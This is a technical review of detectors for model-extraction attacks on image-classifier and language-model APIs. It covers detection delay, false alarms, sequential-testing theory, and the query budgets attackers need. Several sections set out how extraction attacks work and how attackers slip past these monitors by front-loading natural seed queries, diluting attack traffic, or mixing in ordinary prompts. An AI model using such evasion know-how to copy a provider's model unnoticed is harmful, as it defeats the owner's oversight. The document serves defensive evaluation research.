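# Evaluating detectors of model extraction: detection delay, attacker budget and false alarms

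## Model extraction and the detectors that watch for it

Model extraction means copying a machine-learning model by sending it queries and training a second model on the answers. It threatens models that companies keep on their own servers and rent out through an application programming interface (API), often for a fee per query. Customers never see the model's parameters, but each query and its answer form a labelled training example. Someone who collects enough of these can train a substitute without paying for the data and expertise that went into the original. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li et al., 2025) covers such attacks on image classifiers, language models, driving systems and financial risk models. The copy is usually called a surrogate. When the target is a language model and its owner has not agreed to the copying, people more often call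 the process distillation and the copy a student.

*HODA* (Sadeghzadeh, Sobhanian and colleagues, 2022) calls attackers' two broad motives stealing and reconnaissance. An attacker who is stealing wants a surrogate that gives correct answers, while one doing reconnaissance wants a surrogate that behaves like the target, including its mistakes, to rehearse other attacks on the target.

Some defences alter the answers, such as by adding noise to the probabilities that a classifier returns, so that a surrogate trained on them performs worse. Yao, Li and colleagues (2023), in *FDINET*, argue that this can also make the service worse for honest customers, and that adding noise to probabilities doesn't help when the API returns only a label. A detector is a program that leaves the answers alone and instead monitors the stream of queries, raising an alarm when it looks like extraction. The protection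 a detector gives depends on how many queries get through before the alarm, how good a surrogate the attacker can train on the answers to those queries, how often the detector flags ordinary customers, and whether it still works against an attacker who knows about it.

### From queries to a surrogate

*PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) describes a general procedure for copying a neural network. The attacker first gathers unlabelled inputs, called seeds, such as ten photographs of each kind of road sign. The attacker sends them to the target network and stores each answer with its input. An answer may be just a label ("stop sign") or a probability for every class. The attacker then chooses a network architecture and training settings, and trains a first surrogate on the stored pairs.

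Simple attacks end there. In others, the attacker uses the surrogate to create new inputs, queries the target with them, adds the answers to the collection and trains the surrogate again. If each input in the collection yields one new input, the collection doubles every round, so 100 seeds become 200 examples after one round and 3,200 after five. The attacker stops when the query budget runs out.

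Each query costs money and adds to the risk of discovery, so attackers try to learn as much as possible from each one. cleverhans' *In Model Extraction, Don't Just Ask 'How?'* (2020), a post on a machine-learning security blog, treats this as the problem of learning from few labels. In active learning, for example, the learner starts with unlabelled inputs and requests labels mainly for those it is most uncertain about. Semi-supervised learning trains on unlabelled inputs as well as labelled ones, so an attacker who uses it learns partly from data that never passes through the API, where a detector could monitor it.

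### Three sources of queries

Some attackers start with a few natural inputs and generate the rest. The standard method, Jacobian-based dataset augmentation, takes an image that the target has already labelled, uses the surrogate to calculate whether raising or lowering each pixel's value would make that label less likely, and changes every pixel by the same small amount in the chosen direction. Over several rounds, the images move towards the border between classes, where the target's answers reveal most about how it divides them. Juuti and colleagues noticed that the new images soon begin to overlap and add little information. Their T-RND attack moves images towards a randomly chosen class instead, and their COLOR attack shifts the colour channels at random. Other attackers need no natural inputs and send random noise or the output of a generative network trained for the purpose.

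A second source is natural data from another domain. In the Knockoff Nets attack, the attacker sends photographs from a large public collection, whether or not they show anything the target was built to recognise. Sadeghzadeh and colleagues ran it against a classifier for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes, using images from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with a hundred classes. These images have no special resemblance to one another, and only their subject matter is out of place. An ordinary customer may occasionally send an unrelated picture too.

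Attackers can query a language model with task datasets. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks in Large Language Model API Traffic* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) takes its attack queries from four published methods. One wraps questions from the reading-comprehension dataset SQuAD in a prompt template, two draw on Wikipedia text, and the last generates its own medical questions. Many of these queries would pass for a customer's requests, so the detector examines the make-up of a large batch of queries rather than judging each query alone.

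### Measuring the surrogate

Accuracy is the share of test inputs on which the surrogate gives the true label. Agreement, which many papers call fidelity, is the share on which it gives the same label as the target. If the target misclassifies a dirty road sign and the surrogate repeats the error, the surrogate loses accuracy but gains agreement. Accuracy is therefore the better measure for an attacker who wants to steal a working model, while agreement is better for one who wants to learn about the target.

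Agreement also depends on the inputs used to measure it. Juuti and colleagues measured it on held-out natural images and on images drawn at random from all possible images, nearly all of which look like static. The attack with the best agreement on the random images did badly on actual handwritten digits. For the natural images they used a macro-averaged F-score, which combines missed and mistaken labels within each class and then weights all classes equally, so a surrogate cannot score well by copying the target only on common road signs.

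The remaining measure is the transfer rate of adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels them. An attacker can craft these on a surrogate and then try them on the target. The transfer rate is the share that the target also mislabels. A non-targeted attack succeeds if the target gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack, which is usually harder, succeeds only if the target gives the wrong label the attacker chose. Transfer rates mean little without the size of the permitted alteration, since larger changes transfer more easily but are also easier for a person to see.

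A change to an attack can improve one measure and barely affect another. When Juuti and colleagues gave the attacker full probabilities instead of labels, transfer improved but agreement barely did. Sadeghzadeh and colleagues, who used other attacks and harder photographs, found that probabilities raised both accuracy and agreement considerably. A claim that an attack "succeeded" should therefore specify the measure and the kind of answer the API returned.

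### How the detectors compute a score

A detector of this kind keeps a record of what a client has sent and reduces it to a number, the score. The window is the batch of queries used to compute one score. The provider picks a threshold in advance, and the detector raises an alarm when a score falls on the wrong side of it. Calibration means choosing the threshold from ordinary traffic so that false alarms stay near a tolerable rate.

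**PRADA**, the detector of Juuti and colleagues, uses distances between images. After the target assigns a query to a class, PRADA finds the distance to the nearest earlier query stored for that class and adds that distance to a list for the client. To save memory, it stores the query itself only if the distance is large enough. Juuti and colleagues expect an ordinary client's distances to roughly follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. Manufactured queries sit a fixed step from their parents, which puts spikes in the curve. Once the list holds more than 100 distances, PRADA discards extreme values and applies the Shapiro–Wilk test, a standard normality test whose statistic ranges from 0 to 1 and falls as the data depart from the bell curve. PRADA raises an alarm when the statistic drops below the threshold. The first query in each class yields no distance, so a client of a ten-class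 model has to send somewhat more than 100 queries before PRADA can react.

**SEAT** (Zhang, Chen and Wagner, 2021) looks for pairs of similar queries. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) had earlier used this idea to detect people searching for adversarial examples. Chen and colleagues trained an encoder, a network that turns each image into a short list of numbers and places an image close to its rotated or shifted versions. They did not compare images pixel by pixel because even a slight rotation changes many pixels. Their detector compares each query with its nearest neighbours in the account's recent history. SEAT uses a similarity encoder, hardened by adversarial training, to detect extraction, and judges an account by the similar pairs among its queries. For text, Liu and colleagues adapted the score to be the share of all pairs in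 a window that are more alike than 99 per cent of pairs in ordinary traffic. Sadeghzadeh and colleagues point out that the approach is limited because an attacker who sends unrelated natural photographs produces few similar pairs.

**HODA**, from Sadeghzadeh and colleagues, monitors how hard each account's queries are to classify. It runs every query through copies of the target model saved at intervals during training, five in one version and eleven in another. If the five copies label a picture deer, horse, horse, horse, horse, the label settled at the second copy, so the picture is fairly easy. If the label keeps changing until the last copy, the picture is hard. Labels tend to settle early for images like those in the training data and late for attackers' images, whether synthetic or borrowed. HODA keeps a histogram for each account of how many queries settled at each copy. After a set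 number of queries, 100 in the basic test, it compares the histogram with a normal one by Pearson distance, which is one minus the correlation and runs from 0 for the same shape to 2 for the opposite. Sadeghzadeh and colleagues set the threshold at the largest distance they found among 40,000 random sequences of normal images. HODA stores very little per account, but the provider must run several models on every query.

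Yao and colleagues also use the target model's internal features. Their detector, FDINET, measures how far a query's features lie from those of typical training images in the same class. A small classifier trained on these distances classifies each query, and FDINET combines the results by vote over a batch.

The other two detectors rest on **maximum mean discrepancy** (MMD), a measure of how different two collections of points are. It starts from a kernel k(a, b), a number that is close to 1 when two points nearly coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart. For a collection X with members x and x′, and a collection Y with members y and y′,

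MMD²(X, Y) = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y).

Each of the first two averages covers pairs of different points within one collection, and the last covers pairs with one point from each collection. The result is near zero when both collections come from the same source, because points are then about as close across the collections as within them. The result grows when the sources differ, because the last average shrinks.

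*Stateful Detection of Model Extraction Attacks* (Pal, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) presents **VarDetect**, which computes the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between a client's recent queries and the target's training data in a learned space. The provider learns this space by training a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses images into a few numbers and reconstructs them, to map training images to one region and noisy versions of them to another. Its training includes no attacks, but Pal and colleagues expected attackers' queries to land nearer the noisy region. VarDetect keeps each client's latest 100 queries and recomputes the score as new queries replace old ones. Pal and colleagues leave the threshold to the provider, who may set several, each with a more serious alarm.

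The **traffic-window test** of Liu and colleagues applies the same measure, MMD, to language-model traffic. An off-the-shelf sentence encoder turns each query into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. The window is larger, 1,500 queries by default, and can mix traffic from many accounts or hold traffic from just one. The test computes MMD between the window and each of 20 random batches of past benign traffic, then averages the results, so it doesn't need the target's training data. To set the threshold, Liu and colleagues compared benign batches with one another 1,000 times and took the 95th percentile of the scores. Fewer than one in twenty ordinary windows should raise an alarm, because the threshold comes from single comparisons and an average of 20 varies less.

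### An imagined stream

Suppose the provider of a road-sign classifier scores each account after every 100 queries and raises an alarm when the score exceeds 0.30. There are two active accounts. Account A belongs to a firm testing a dashboard camera, and account B belongs to an attacker who sends 250 ordinary photographs as seeds, then sends altered copies of them. The scores in this example are invented.

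| Queries sent by the account | Score of A (camera firm) | Score of B (attacker) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| 200 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| 300 | 0.34: false alarm | 0.27 |
| 400 | 0.10 | 0.41: first true alarm |
| 500 | 0.09 | 0.46 |

Account A sets off a false alarm in its third window because the car drove slowly towards one sign and the camera sent dozens of nearly identical pictures. Account B, the attacker, passes in the same window because ordinary seeds still make up half its queries and dilute the altered copies. Its first alarm comes at 400 queries, so the detection delay is 400. The count starts from the attacker's first query and includes the seeds, because the attacker keeps all 400 answers and can train a surrogate on them whatever the provider does next. The attacker's capability at alarm is the quality of the surrogate that those answers allow.

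The provider decides separately how to respond to a detection. In Pal and colleagues' scheme, a security team inspects the account. In Chen and colleagues' scheme, the provider cancels the account, either at once or after a random number of further queries. The random delay makes it harder for the attacker to tell which query led to detection.

Moving the threshold changes both kinds of error. At 0.45 the camera firm doesn't trigger the alarm, but the attacker gets 500 answers before it sounds. At 0.25 the alarm sounds after 300 answers, but any ordinary client whose score falls between 0.25 and 0.30 now triggers it as well.

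## Detection delay: how many queries pass before the alarm

Account B, the attacker in the road-sign example, set off its first true alarm at 400 queries. Statisticians call such a number a stopping time, because the decision to stop at query n depends only on queries 1 to n. If s(n) is the score after n queries and h is the threshold, then

T = the smallest n at which s(n) crosses h,

and T is infinite if the score never crosses.

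Papers count T from different starting points. Detection delay is counted from the account's first query, which gives 400 for account B. B sent 250 ordinary photographs before its first altered copy, so its delay after the change was only 150 queries. The detector also computed a score only once every 100 queries. Because of this minimum window, even the crudest attack could not have raised an alarm before query 100.

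The count from the first query is the number of answers the provider has given away, and the delay after the change shows researchers how sensitive the score is. A reported delay of 120 queries may mean that the detector needed 120 queries of evidence, or that it could not run a test until query 111.

### PRADA's speed table

Juuti and colleagues replayed four attacks, one query at a time, and recorded when PRADA first raised an alarm. The targets were a classifier of handwritten digits (MNIST, ten classes) and one of German traffic signs (GTSRB, 43 classes). One attack was the standard Jacobian-based augmentation, and two were their own, T-RND and COLOR. The fourth, from earlier work by Tramèr and others, starts with random noise and then searches along lines between known points for the border between classes. PRADA raises an alarm when a score falls below a threshold, so a higher threshold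 makes it more sensitive.

| Queries sent before the first alarm | MNIST, threshold 0.95 | MNIST, threshold 0.96 | GTSRB, threshold 0.87 | GTSRB, threshold 0.90 | GTSRB, threshold 0.94 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobian-based | 120 | 120 | 430 | 430 | 430 |
| T-RND | 140 | 130 | missed | missed | 440 |
| COLOR | not run | not run | 550 | 480 | 440 |
| Line search from noise | 5,560 | 5,560 | 5,020 | 5,020 | 5,020 |
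| *Benign 50-query chunks flagged* | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.1%, leaving out one kind of client |

The attackers who started from natural images had ten seeds per class, or 100 for MNIST and 430 for GTSRB. Nearly all their alarms came soon after the seeds ran out. While the attacker sends seeds, PRADA's list of distances looks like an ordinary client's, and the spike that reveals the attack appears only with the first manufactured images. At query 120 on MNIST, the list holds 110 distances. The 20 manufactured images contributed 20 of these, which was enough to distort the distribution.

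The MNIST figures are of little use for judging PRADA's sensitivity, however, because PRADA needs at least 101 distances and so cannot raise an alarm on a ten-class model before query 111, eleven queries after the seeds ran out. The traffic-sign figures are more informative. PRADA began testing no later than query 144, raised no alarm through nearly 300 more seeds, and detected the Jacobian-based attack almost as soon as the manufactured images began. The published counts are all multiples of ten, so the reported 430 may be off by a few queries. Detecting COLOR took another 120 queries after the change at the lowest threshold and about 10 at the highest.

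The attacker therefore controls most of the delay. In another experiment, Juuti and colleagues gave the attacker 50 seeds per class. An attacker who started with that many would send 500 natural images to the digit classifier, or 2,150 to the sign classifier, before there were any unusual queries for PRADA to detect. The answers to the seeds alone are enough to train a partial surrogate. PRADA never discards old distances, apart from extreme values at each test, so starting with more natural images leaves more ordinary distances in the list to mask the spike.

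The line-search attack changed its behaviour after 5,000 random queries. PRADA then needed another 560 queries to detect it on MNIST but only 20 on GTSRB. Juuti and colleagues were not worried by the total because this attack is slow to copy a neural network.

### Attacks that never raise an alarm

PRADA missed T-RND on traffic signs at the two lower thresholds. That attack changes each pixel by a large step, 64 on a scale of 255, and the resulting distances happened to be similar to those between natural sign images. With the threshold raised to 0.94, PRADA detected the attack after 440 queries. But at that threshold it also raised many false alarms on a simulated car driving towards one sign after another, so a provider with such customers could not use it. The 0.1 per cent false-alarm rate in the table excludes that client.

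A missed attack has no detection delay, so averaging over only the detected attacks can make a detector look faster for missing the hard ones. At the threshold of 0.87, PRADA caught three attacks, with a mean delay of exactly 2,000 queries, and missed T-RND. Suppose a better detector gave the same results on those three and also caught T-RND, but only after 20,000 queries. Its mean delay would be 6,500 queries, more than three times PRADA's.

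Statisticians treat a miss as a censored observation, because the true T is known only to exceed the number of queries sent. One remedy is to enter the attacker's whole budget as the delay. T-RND sent 110,880 queries to the sign classifier when Juuti and colleagues measured its surrogate. If PRADA monitored all of them without raising an alarm, the mean delay at 0.87 is at least 29,220 queries rather than 2,000. This mean depends heavily on the budget, so a paper would have to state both. The median is less sensitive to the budget and stays finite as long as the detector catches more than half the attacks.

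The most informative summary is a curve showing the share of attacks caught by query n. For PRADA at 0.87, the curve stays at zero until query 430, when it rises to a quarter. It reaches a half at query 550 and three quarters at query 5,020, then stays flat. This shows both how quickly attacks are caught and that one of the four is missed. With only four attacks, the curve is very coarse, and the speed table gives a single count for each attack, which doesn't show how much the count would vary if the attacker started from different seeds.

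### Detection rate at a fixed window

Later papers usually fix the number of queries and report the share of attackers caught. Sadeghzadeh and colleagues did this to compare HODA with PRADA and VarDetect, simulating 10,000 attackers for each attack and 10,000 benign users. Each simulated user sent a set number of queries and was tested once, at the end. They used benign sequences to set a separate threshold for each detector and window size, and no detector flagged more than 0.15 per cent of the benign users. These are the detection rates, in per cent, for the CIFAR-10 target. JBRAND is their version of T-RND, and HODA-5 and HODA-11 use five and eleven saved copies of the model.

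| Detector | Queries | Jacobian-based | JBRAND | Knockoff, CIFAR-100 images | Knockoff, TinyImageNet images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRADA | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| PRADA | 500 | 96.7 | 94.2 | 4.4 | 1.6 |
| VarDetect | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0.7 | 16.6 |
| VarDetect | 500 | 100 | 100 | 73.8 | 100 |
| HODA-11 | 50 | 100 | 100 | 99.9 | 99.7 |
| HODA-11 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| HODA-5 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 93.8 | 93.9 |
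| HODA-5 | 200 | 100 | 100 | 99.3 | 99.2 |

PRADA catches no attackers at 100 queries but more than 94 per cent of the synthetic attacks at 500. It misses the attackers at 100 queries because its score barely separates them from benign users, not because the threshold is badly placed. Sadeghzadeh and colleagues reported an AUC between 0.49 and 0.54 for PRADA at 100 queries, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen attacker gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen benign user, and it does not depend on the threshold. On TinyImageNet images at 100 queries, VarDetect's score ranked most attackers above most benign users, with an AUC of 0.943, but its strict threshold missed five attackers in six.

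On the CIFAR-100 target, PRADA detected no attackers even at 500 queries. At 1,000 queries it detected 67 and 74 per cent of attackers using the two synthetic attacks, but none of the Knockoff attackers, for whom its AUC was 0.13 with one image collection and 0.28 with the other. AUCs this far below 0.5 mean that PRADA usually rated the attackers' streams as more normal than the benign ones. HODA-11 detected between 89 and 100 per cent of attackers at 50 queries and all of them at 100.

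The result "100 per cent at 100 queries" can fairly be read as a detection delay of 100 for Knockoff attacks, because these attackers send the same kind of borrowed photograph from start to finish. The figure doesn't measure delay for the synthetic attacks, because Sadeghzadeh and colleagues drew each simulated attacker's queries at random from all 50,000 queries of an attack, keeping them in order. The Jacobian-based attack on CIFAR-10 opened with 500 natural seeds, only 1 per cent of the total, so a typical draw of 100 contained one seed. The first 100 queries from a real account running this attack would all be seeds.

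HODA as published tests an account once, when its query count reaches the set number. On such an account it would examine 100 natural photographs from the target's own test collection and very probably let the attacker pass. If a provider restarted the count every 100 queries, the first window containing any manufactured images would end at query 600. The delay could then correctly be reported as about 100 queries, which is how much attack material HODA needs, or as about 600, which is how many answers the attacker gets.

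The way the queries were sampled may also have hurt PRADA. It relies on the fixed distance between a manufactured image and its parent, and if the 100 queries came from all over the attack, few manufactured images had their parents in the same sample. In any case, 100 queries to a ten-class model yield at most about 90 distances, too few for PRADA's original rule to run a test. The zeros at 100 queries are therefore consistent with the delays of 120 to 140 queries on MNIST.

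### Larger windows for diluted traffic

When a window mixes queries from many clients, the provider has to wait for it to fill, although the attacker supplies only part of it. Liu and colleagues varied the window size of their MMD test on five pairings of attack and ordinary language-model traffic. When attackers sent 5 per cent of the queries, the test detected the attack in 1.2 per cent of 100-query windows and 74.4 per cent of 1,500-query windows. When they sent 10 per cent, detection rose from 4.8 to 93.6 per cent between the same two window sizes. False alarms stayed between 0 and 1.2 per cent of windows at every size, so false alarms alone might have produced the 1.2 per cent detection rate.

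The formula for MMD explains the steep rise. If a share r of the queries comes from the attacker, the true MMD² between the mixed traffic and ordinary traffic is r² times that of a pure attack. At 5 per cent, it is one four-hundredth as large. Chance variation between benign batches is roughly inversely proportional to the window size. Halving the attacker's share cuts the true MMD² to a quarter, so the provider needs a window about four times as large to detect the attack.

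Testing the same traffic in smaller windows does not make up for the lower detection rate in each window. Fifteen windows of 100 queries cover as much traffic as one of 1,500. If each small window independently had a 1.2 per cent chance of an alarm, the chance of at least one alarm would be about 17 per cent, far below the 74.4 per cent for the single large window. With 10 per cent attack traffic, the chances are 52 per cent for the fifteen small windows and 93.6 per cent for the large one. Each extra test could also raise a false alarm.

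With the large window, the alarm comes after fairly few of the attacker's queries. When 5 per cent of queries are the attacker's, a 1,500-query window contains 75 of them. If successive windows were independent, the provider would wait 1.34 windows on average, during which the attacker would send about 100 queries. With 100-query windows, the same calculation gives 83 windows and more than 400 of the attacker's queries. These figures are rough because the detection rates are averages over pairings of very different difficulty. Over all fourteen pairings in the main experiment, the test caught 59.0 per cent of windows when the attacker's share was 5 per cent. Liu and colleagues did not test a detector that carries evidence over from one window to the next.

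### What sequential-detection theory predicts

Statisticians have studied how to accumulate evidence since the 1940s. Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, took the case in which a stream is of one kind or the other from the start. Let f₀(x) be the probability that an ordinary client sends query x, and f₁(x) the probability that an attacker does. Each query contributes

Z = ln[f₁(x) / f₀(x)],

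which is positive if the attacker is likelier to send it. The test adds up the contributions. Wald's full version also has a lower limit, at which the tester accepts the stream as ordinary and stops. A provider that never stops watching needs only the upper limit, ln(1/α), where α is the tolerable chance that an ordinary client ever raises an alarm. This limit works because, for an ordinary client, the running product of the ratios f₁/f₀ behaves like the stake in a fair game. It starts at 1, its expected next value always equals its present value, and such a quantity has at most a chance α of ever reaching 1/α.

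During an attack the sum rises by an average of D per query, where D is the mean of Z over the attacker's queries. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the attacker's queries differ in distribution from ordinary ones. A sum that has to reach ln(1/α) and climbs by D at each step takes about

delay ≈ ln(1/α) / D.

With α at 1 per cent, ln(1/α) is 4.6, so the delay, ln(1/α)/D, is about 230 queries if D is 0.02 per query and about 2,300 if D is 0.002. Making α ten times stricter, at 0.1 per cent, raises the delay only from 230 queries to 345, while making the attacker ten times harder to distinguish multiplies it by ten. The formula gives an average and ignores the small amount by which the last query overshoots the limit. If the queries' contributions are roughly normally distributed, the standard deviation around 230 is about 150 queries, so some attackers will get well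 past 400.

Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, gives a way to attach these values of D to actual behaviour. Suppose a share p of ordinary queries concerns a useful topic, and the attacker raises that share to c while otherwise copying ordinary traffic. Then

D = c ln(c/p) + (1 − c) ln[(1 − c)/(1 − p)].

In the public chatbot logs that Khilar studied, p for mathematics was 1.48 per cent. An attacker who raises it to about 4.5 per cent produces a D of 0.02, while raising it to only about 2.3 per cent produces a D of 0.002. For small increases, D grows with the square of the excess c − p, so halving the excess roughly quadruples the delay. The MMD signal similarly grows with the square of the attacker's share.

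Wald's sum has a weakness when an account turns hostile late. Ordinary queries pull the sum down. If they do so by 0.02 each, 1,000 of them take it to −20, and the attacker can then send about 1,000 queries before the sum even returns to zero. E. S. Page's cumulative-sum test of 1954, usually called CUSUM, removes the problem with a floor:

W(n) = the larger of 0 and W(n − 1) + Z(n).

The test raises an alarm when W reaches a limit a. Ordinary queries can never push W below zero, so an attacker can't offset later attack queries by sending many ordinary ones first.

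Because of the floor, a CUSUM that runs forever on benign traffic will eventually raise a false alarm, so the chance of ever raising one can't be held to a fixed α. Page instead used the average run length to false alarm, γ, which is the mean number of benign queries before a false alarm. Setting a to ln γ guarantees an average run length of at least γ. With D at 0.02, the delay is about 460 queries for a γ of 10,000 and about 690 for a γ of a million. With D at 0.002, these delays become 4,600 and 6,900.

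The delay also depends on when the change occurs and on what came before it. According to *Change, dependence, and discovery* (Tartakovsky, Bartroff and colleagues, 2025), no single test minimises the expected delay for every possible moment of change. In *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*, Lorden (1971) therefore judged a test by its longest expected delay after the change, over all moments of change and all earlier histories. Lorden showed that for large γ no test can reduce this delay below about ln γ / D, and that CUSUM achieves this bound. George Moustakides proved in 1986 that CUSUM is exactly optimal by this standard. Pollak, in *Optimal Detection of a Change in Distribution*, used a milder standard that averages over the earlier history, given that no false alarm has occurred. Lorden's standard suits extraction better because the attacker chooses the seeds and therefore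 the history.

Tze Leung Lai later studied a CUSUM that uses only a limited window of recent queries, which saves computation when queries depend on one another. According to Tartakovsky and colleagues, Lai's theory requires a window of at least about ln(1/α)/D queries. With α at 1 per cent, the minimum is about 230 queries for a D of 0.02 and 2,300 for a D of 0.002, so a 100-query window would be too short for either attacker.

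### Where real streams depart from the theory

The formulas assume that the provider knows f₀ and f₁. It has samples of ordinary traffic, but that traffic differs between clients and changes over time. Mei (2006), in *Sequential Change-Point Detection When Unknown Parameters Are Present in the Pre-Change Distribution*, observed that most research sets the false-alarm rate for one given distribution of ordinary data. In Khilar's logs, thresholds set on early weeks were meant to raise an alarm in 1 per cent of attack-free weeks, but they did so in 12 per cent of later ones. The provider knows even less about f₁. Lai's methods can average over a family of possible attacks, but someone has to specify the family, and an attacker may use an attack outside it.

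None of the published detectors described so far computes a likelihood ratio. Each reduces the queries to distances, hardness levels or similar features, and discards any other information that distinguishes the attacker. *Beyond boundaries* (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024) notes that Wald's test needs the fewest queries on average of any test with the same error rates, provided the observations are independent and follow a fixed distribution. Under those conditions, 230 queries is roughly a lower limit, and a practical detector will need more.

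The assumption that fails most plainly is that queries are independent. If half of an attacker's queries are mathematics, compared with 1.48 per cent of ordinary traffic, D is 1.42 and the formula gives a delay of about three queries. Each mathematics question adds 3.5 to Wald's sum, so two in a row push it past the limit of 4.6. If ordinary queries were independent, the chance of two in a row would be about 1 in 4,600. But a student doing homework asks one algebra question after another, and would set off the alarm almost at once. To avoid such false alarms, the provider must raise the limit far above ln(1/α) or model each client's habits, and either choice lengthens the delay. Lai's extension to dependent data allows for such runs in principle, but only if the provider can calculate the probability of each query given all the earlier ones.

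The attack may not continue steadily either. D is constant in the formulas, but an attacker can pause, mix in ordinary questions, or choose new queries based on earlier answers.

Khilar's experiments suggest how long detection takes when a provider accumulates evidence under these conditions. Fifty simulated accounts together sent about 1,640 queries a week, drawn from a set of mathematics problems. When one detector ran a new test each week with a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm, it typically caught the accounts in the first week. Under a stricter rule, which held the chance of *any* false alarm to 1 per cent however long the provider watched, the same detector typically took three weeks, or about 4,900 queries. When ordinary prompts made up half of every account's traffic, the median delay on the weeks used for development rose to three weeks under the weekly test and fifteen weeks,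 or about 24,600 queries, under the stricter rule. On later weeks not used in the design, neither rule typically caught these mixed-traffic accounts within sixteen weeks.

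## Attacker budget: what a useful copy costs and what is held at the alarm

If a useful copy takes twenty million queries, a provider that notices the attack after 24,600 has lost very little. If it takes a thousand, the alarm comes far too late. To interpret a detection delay, one has to know how good a surrogate the attacker can train on a given number of answers. Let Q(n) be the quality of the surrogate that n answers allow. The attacker budget for quality q is then

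B(q) = the smallest n at which Q(n) reaches q.

Papers often report an attack at a single budget, such as 50,000 queries, which gives only one point on the curve Q. To calculate B(q), an evaluator must first choose what Q measures and how high q must be for the copy to count as useful.

Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025), in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, studied extraction attacks on image classifiers and found no common standard for designing or evaluating them, which makes results hard to compare. Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Labeling Oracles*, knew of no work that formally defines a successful extraction. For an attacker who wants accuracy, they suggest counting an extraction as successful if the surrogate performs about as well as the target and costs less than the target cost to build.

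### How the choice of measure changes the budget

Juuti and colleagues trained surrogates at two query budgets. The smaller covered only the natural seeds, ten per class. The larger was the full budget of 102,400 queries on the digit classifier or 110,880 on the traffic-sign classifier. All figures are percentages, and agreement is measured on natural images.

| Target and attack | Agreement, seeds only | Agreement, full budget | Targeted transfer, seeds only | Targeted transfer, full budget |
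|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, Jacobian-based | 40.0 | 95.1 | 1.2 | 10.6 |
| Digits, T-RND | 82.9 | 97.9 | 6.5 | 39.3 |
| Digits, line search from noise | no seeds | 6.3 | no seeds | 1.1 |
| Signs, Jacobian-based | 4.8 | 16.9 | 2.4 | 41.1 |
| Signs, T-RND | 32.0 | 47.6 | 16.9 | 84.8 |
| Signs, COLOR | 32.0 | 62.5 | 16.9 | 27.5 |
| Signs, line search from noise | no seeds | 0.2 | no seeds | 2.1 |

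Which attack produces a useful copy of the sign classifier within 110,880 queries depends on how "useful" is defined. COLOR succeeds if the copy must reach 50 per cent agreement, and T-RND succeeds if the copy must make half of the targeted adversarial examples work, but neither meets both criteria. Juuti and colleagues had tuned the two attacks for these different goals, because large changes to the sign images improved the transfer of adversarial examples but reduced agreement.

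The measures also improve at different stages of an attack. On the digit classifier, agreement on random images stopped rising at about 6,400 queries. Transfer began to climb steeply only after about 12,800 queries, and only for surrogates whose training settings Juuti and colleagues had tuned by cross-validation (testing each setting on answers held back from training).

How an attacker trains the copy can matter more than the queries it sends. The Jacobian-based attack and T-RND both start with 100 natural digits, but after training on these alone, agreement with the target is 40.0 per cent for the Jacobian-based attack and 82.9 per cent for T-RND. Neither attack has sent any synthetic images at that stage, so the gap comes from training. The Jacobian-based attack uses a fixed learning rate and ten passes through the data, while Juuti and colleagues searched for better settings for T-RND.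 The attacker's choice of network also matters. Agreement fell when the copy was simpler than the target, and non-targeted adversarial examples transferred less well for 19 of 20 mismatched pairs of architectures than for matched ones.

The source of the queries has the largest effect. With 50 natural images per class and no manufactured ones, agreement reached 93 per cent on digits and 47 per cent on signs. The sign attack used 2,150 queries and did about as well as T-RND did with 110,880, all but 430 of them manufactured. In that experiment, one extra natural image helped as much as roughly 60 manufactured ones. A detector that counts queries but ignores their content will therefore misjudge how far an attack has got.

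### Quality at 10,000 to 100,000 queries

Sadeghzadeh and colleagues allowed each of four attacks 50,000 queries to a CIFAR-10 classifier with 94.4 per cent accuracy. When the API returned full probabilities, the two Knockoff attacks, which send existing photographs, produced surrogates with 79.9 and 78.9 per cent accuracy. The two attacks that generate their own images produced surrogates with 41.0 and 43.3 per cent accuracy. On the harder CIFAR-100 task, where the target scored 76.4 per cent, the Knockoff surrogates reached 51.1 and 60.4 per cent, and the other two reached 16.4 and 18.8 per cent.

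Returning only labels instead of probabilities lowered all eight results. For Knockoff attacks on the CIFAR-100 classifier, the result fell from 51.1 to 23.2 per cent with CIFAR-10 images and from 60.4 to 32.9 per cent with TinyImageNet images. The provider would not need to detect anyone to get this reduction, but honest customers would also lose the probabilities.

Pal and colleagues measured the surrogate's accuracy at more query budgets, from 10,000 to 100,000, using twelve attacks against three classifiers. The classifiers recognised clothing in small grey images (Fashion-MNIST), German traffic signs, and house numbers in street photographs (SVHN). The table gives the surrogate's accuracy, in per cent, for one attack of each kind. The photograph attack draws on ImageNet, a very large public image collection, and picks pictures that lie near the borders between classes and differ from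 one another.

| Target | Attack | 10,000 queries | 20,000 | 30,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | Random noise | 15.6 | 21.3 | 15.9 | 25.3 |
| Clothing | Jacobian-based | 80.9 | 82.6 | 83.9 | 84.7 |
| Clothing | Photographs | 71.8 | 81.4 | 80.4 | 80.8 |
| Signs | Random noise | 17.6 | 33.5 | 44.2 | 69.1 |
| Signs | Jacobian-based | 74.0 | 82.3 | 85.8 | 90.4 |
| Signs | Photographs | 56.2 | 68.8 | 71.8 | 84.5 |
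| House numbers | Random noise | 16.4 | 38.6 | 45.2 | 50.7 |
| House numbers | Jacobian-based | 57.2 | 59.8 | 65.0 | 71.1 |
| House numbers | Photographs | 67.9 | 72.6 | 77.2 | 82.5 |

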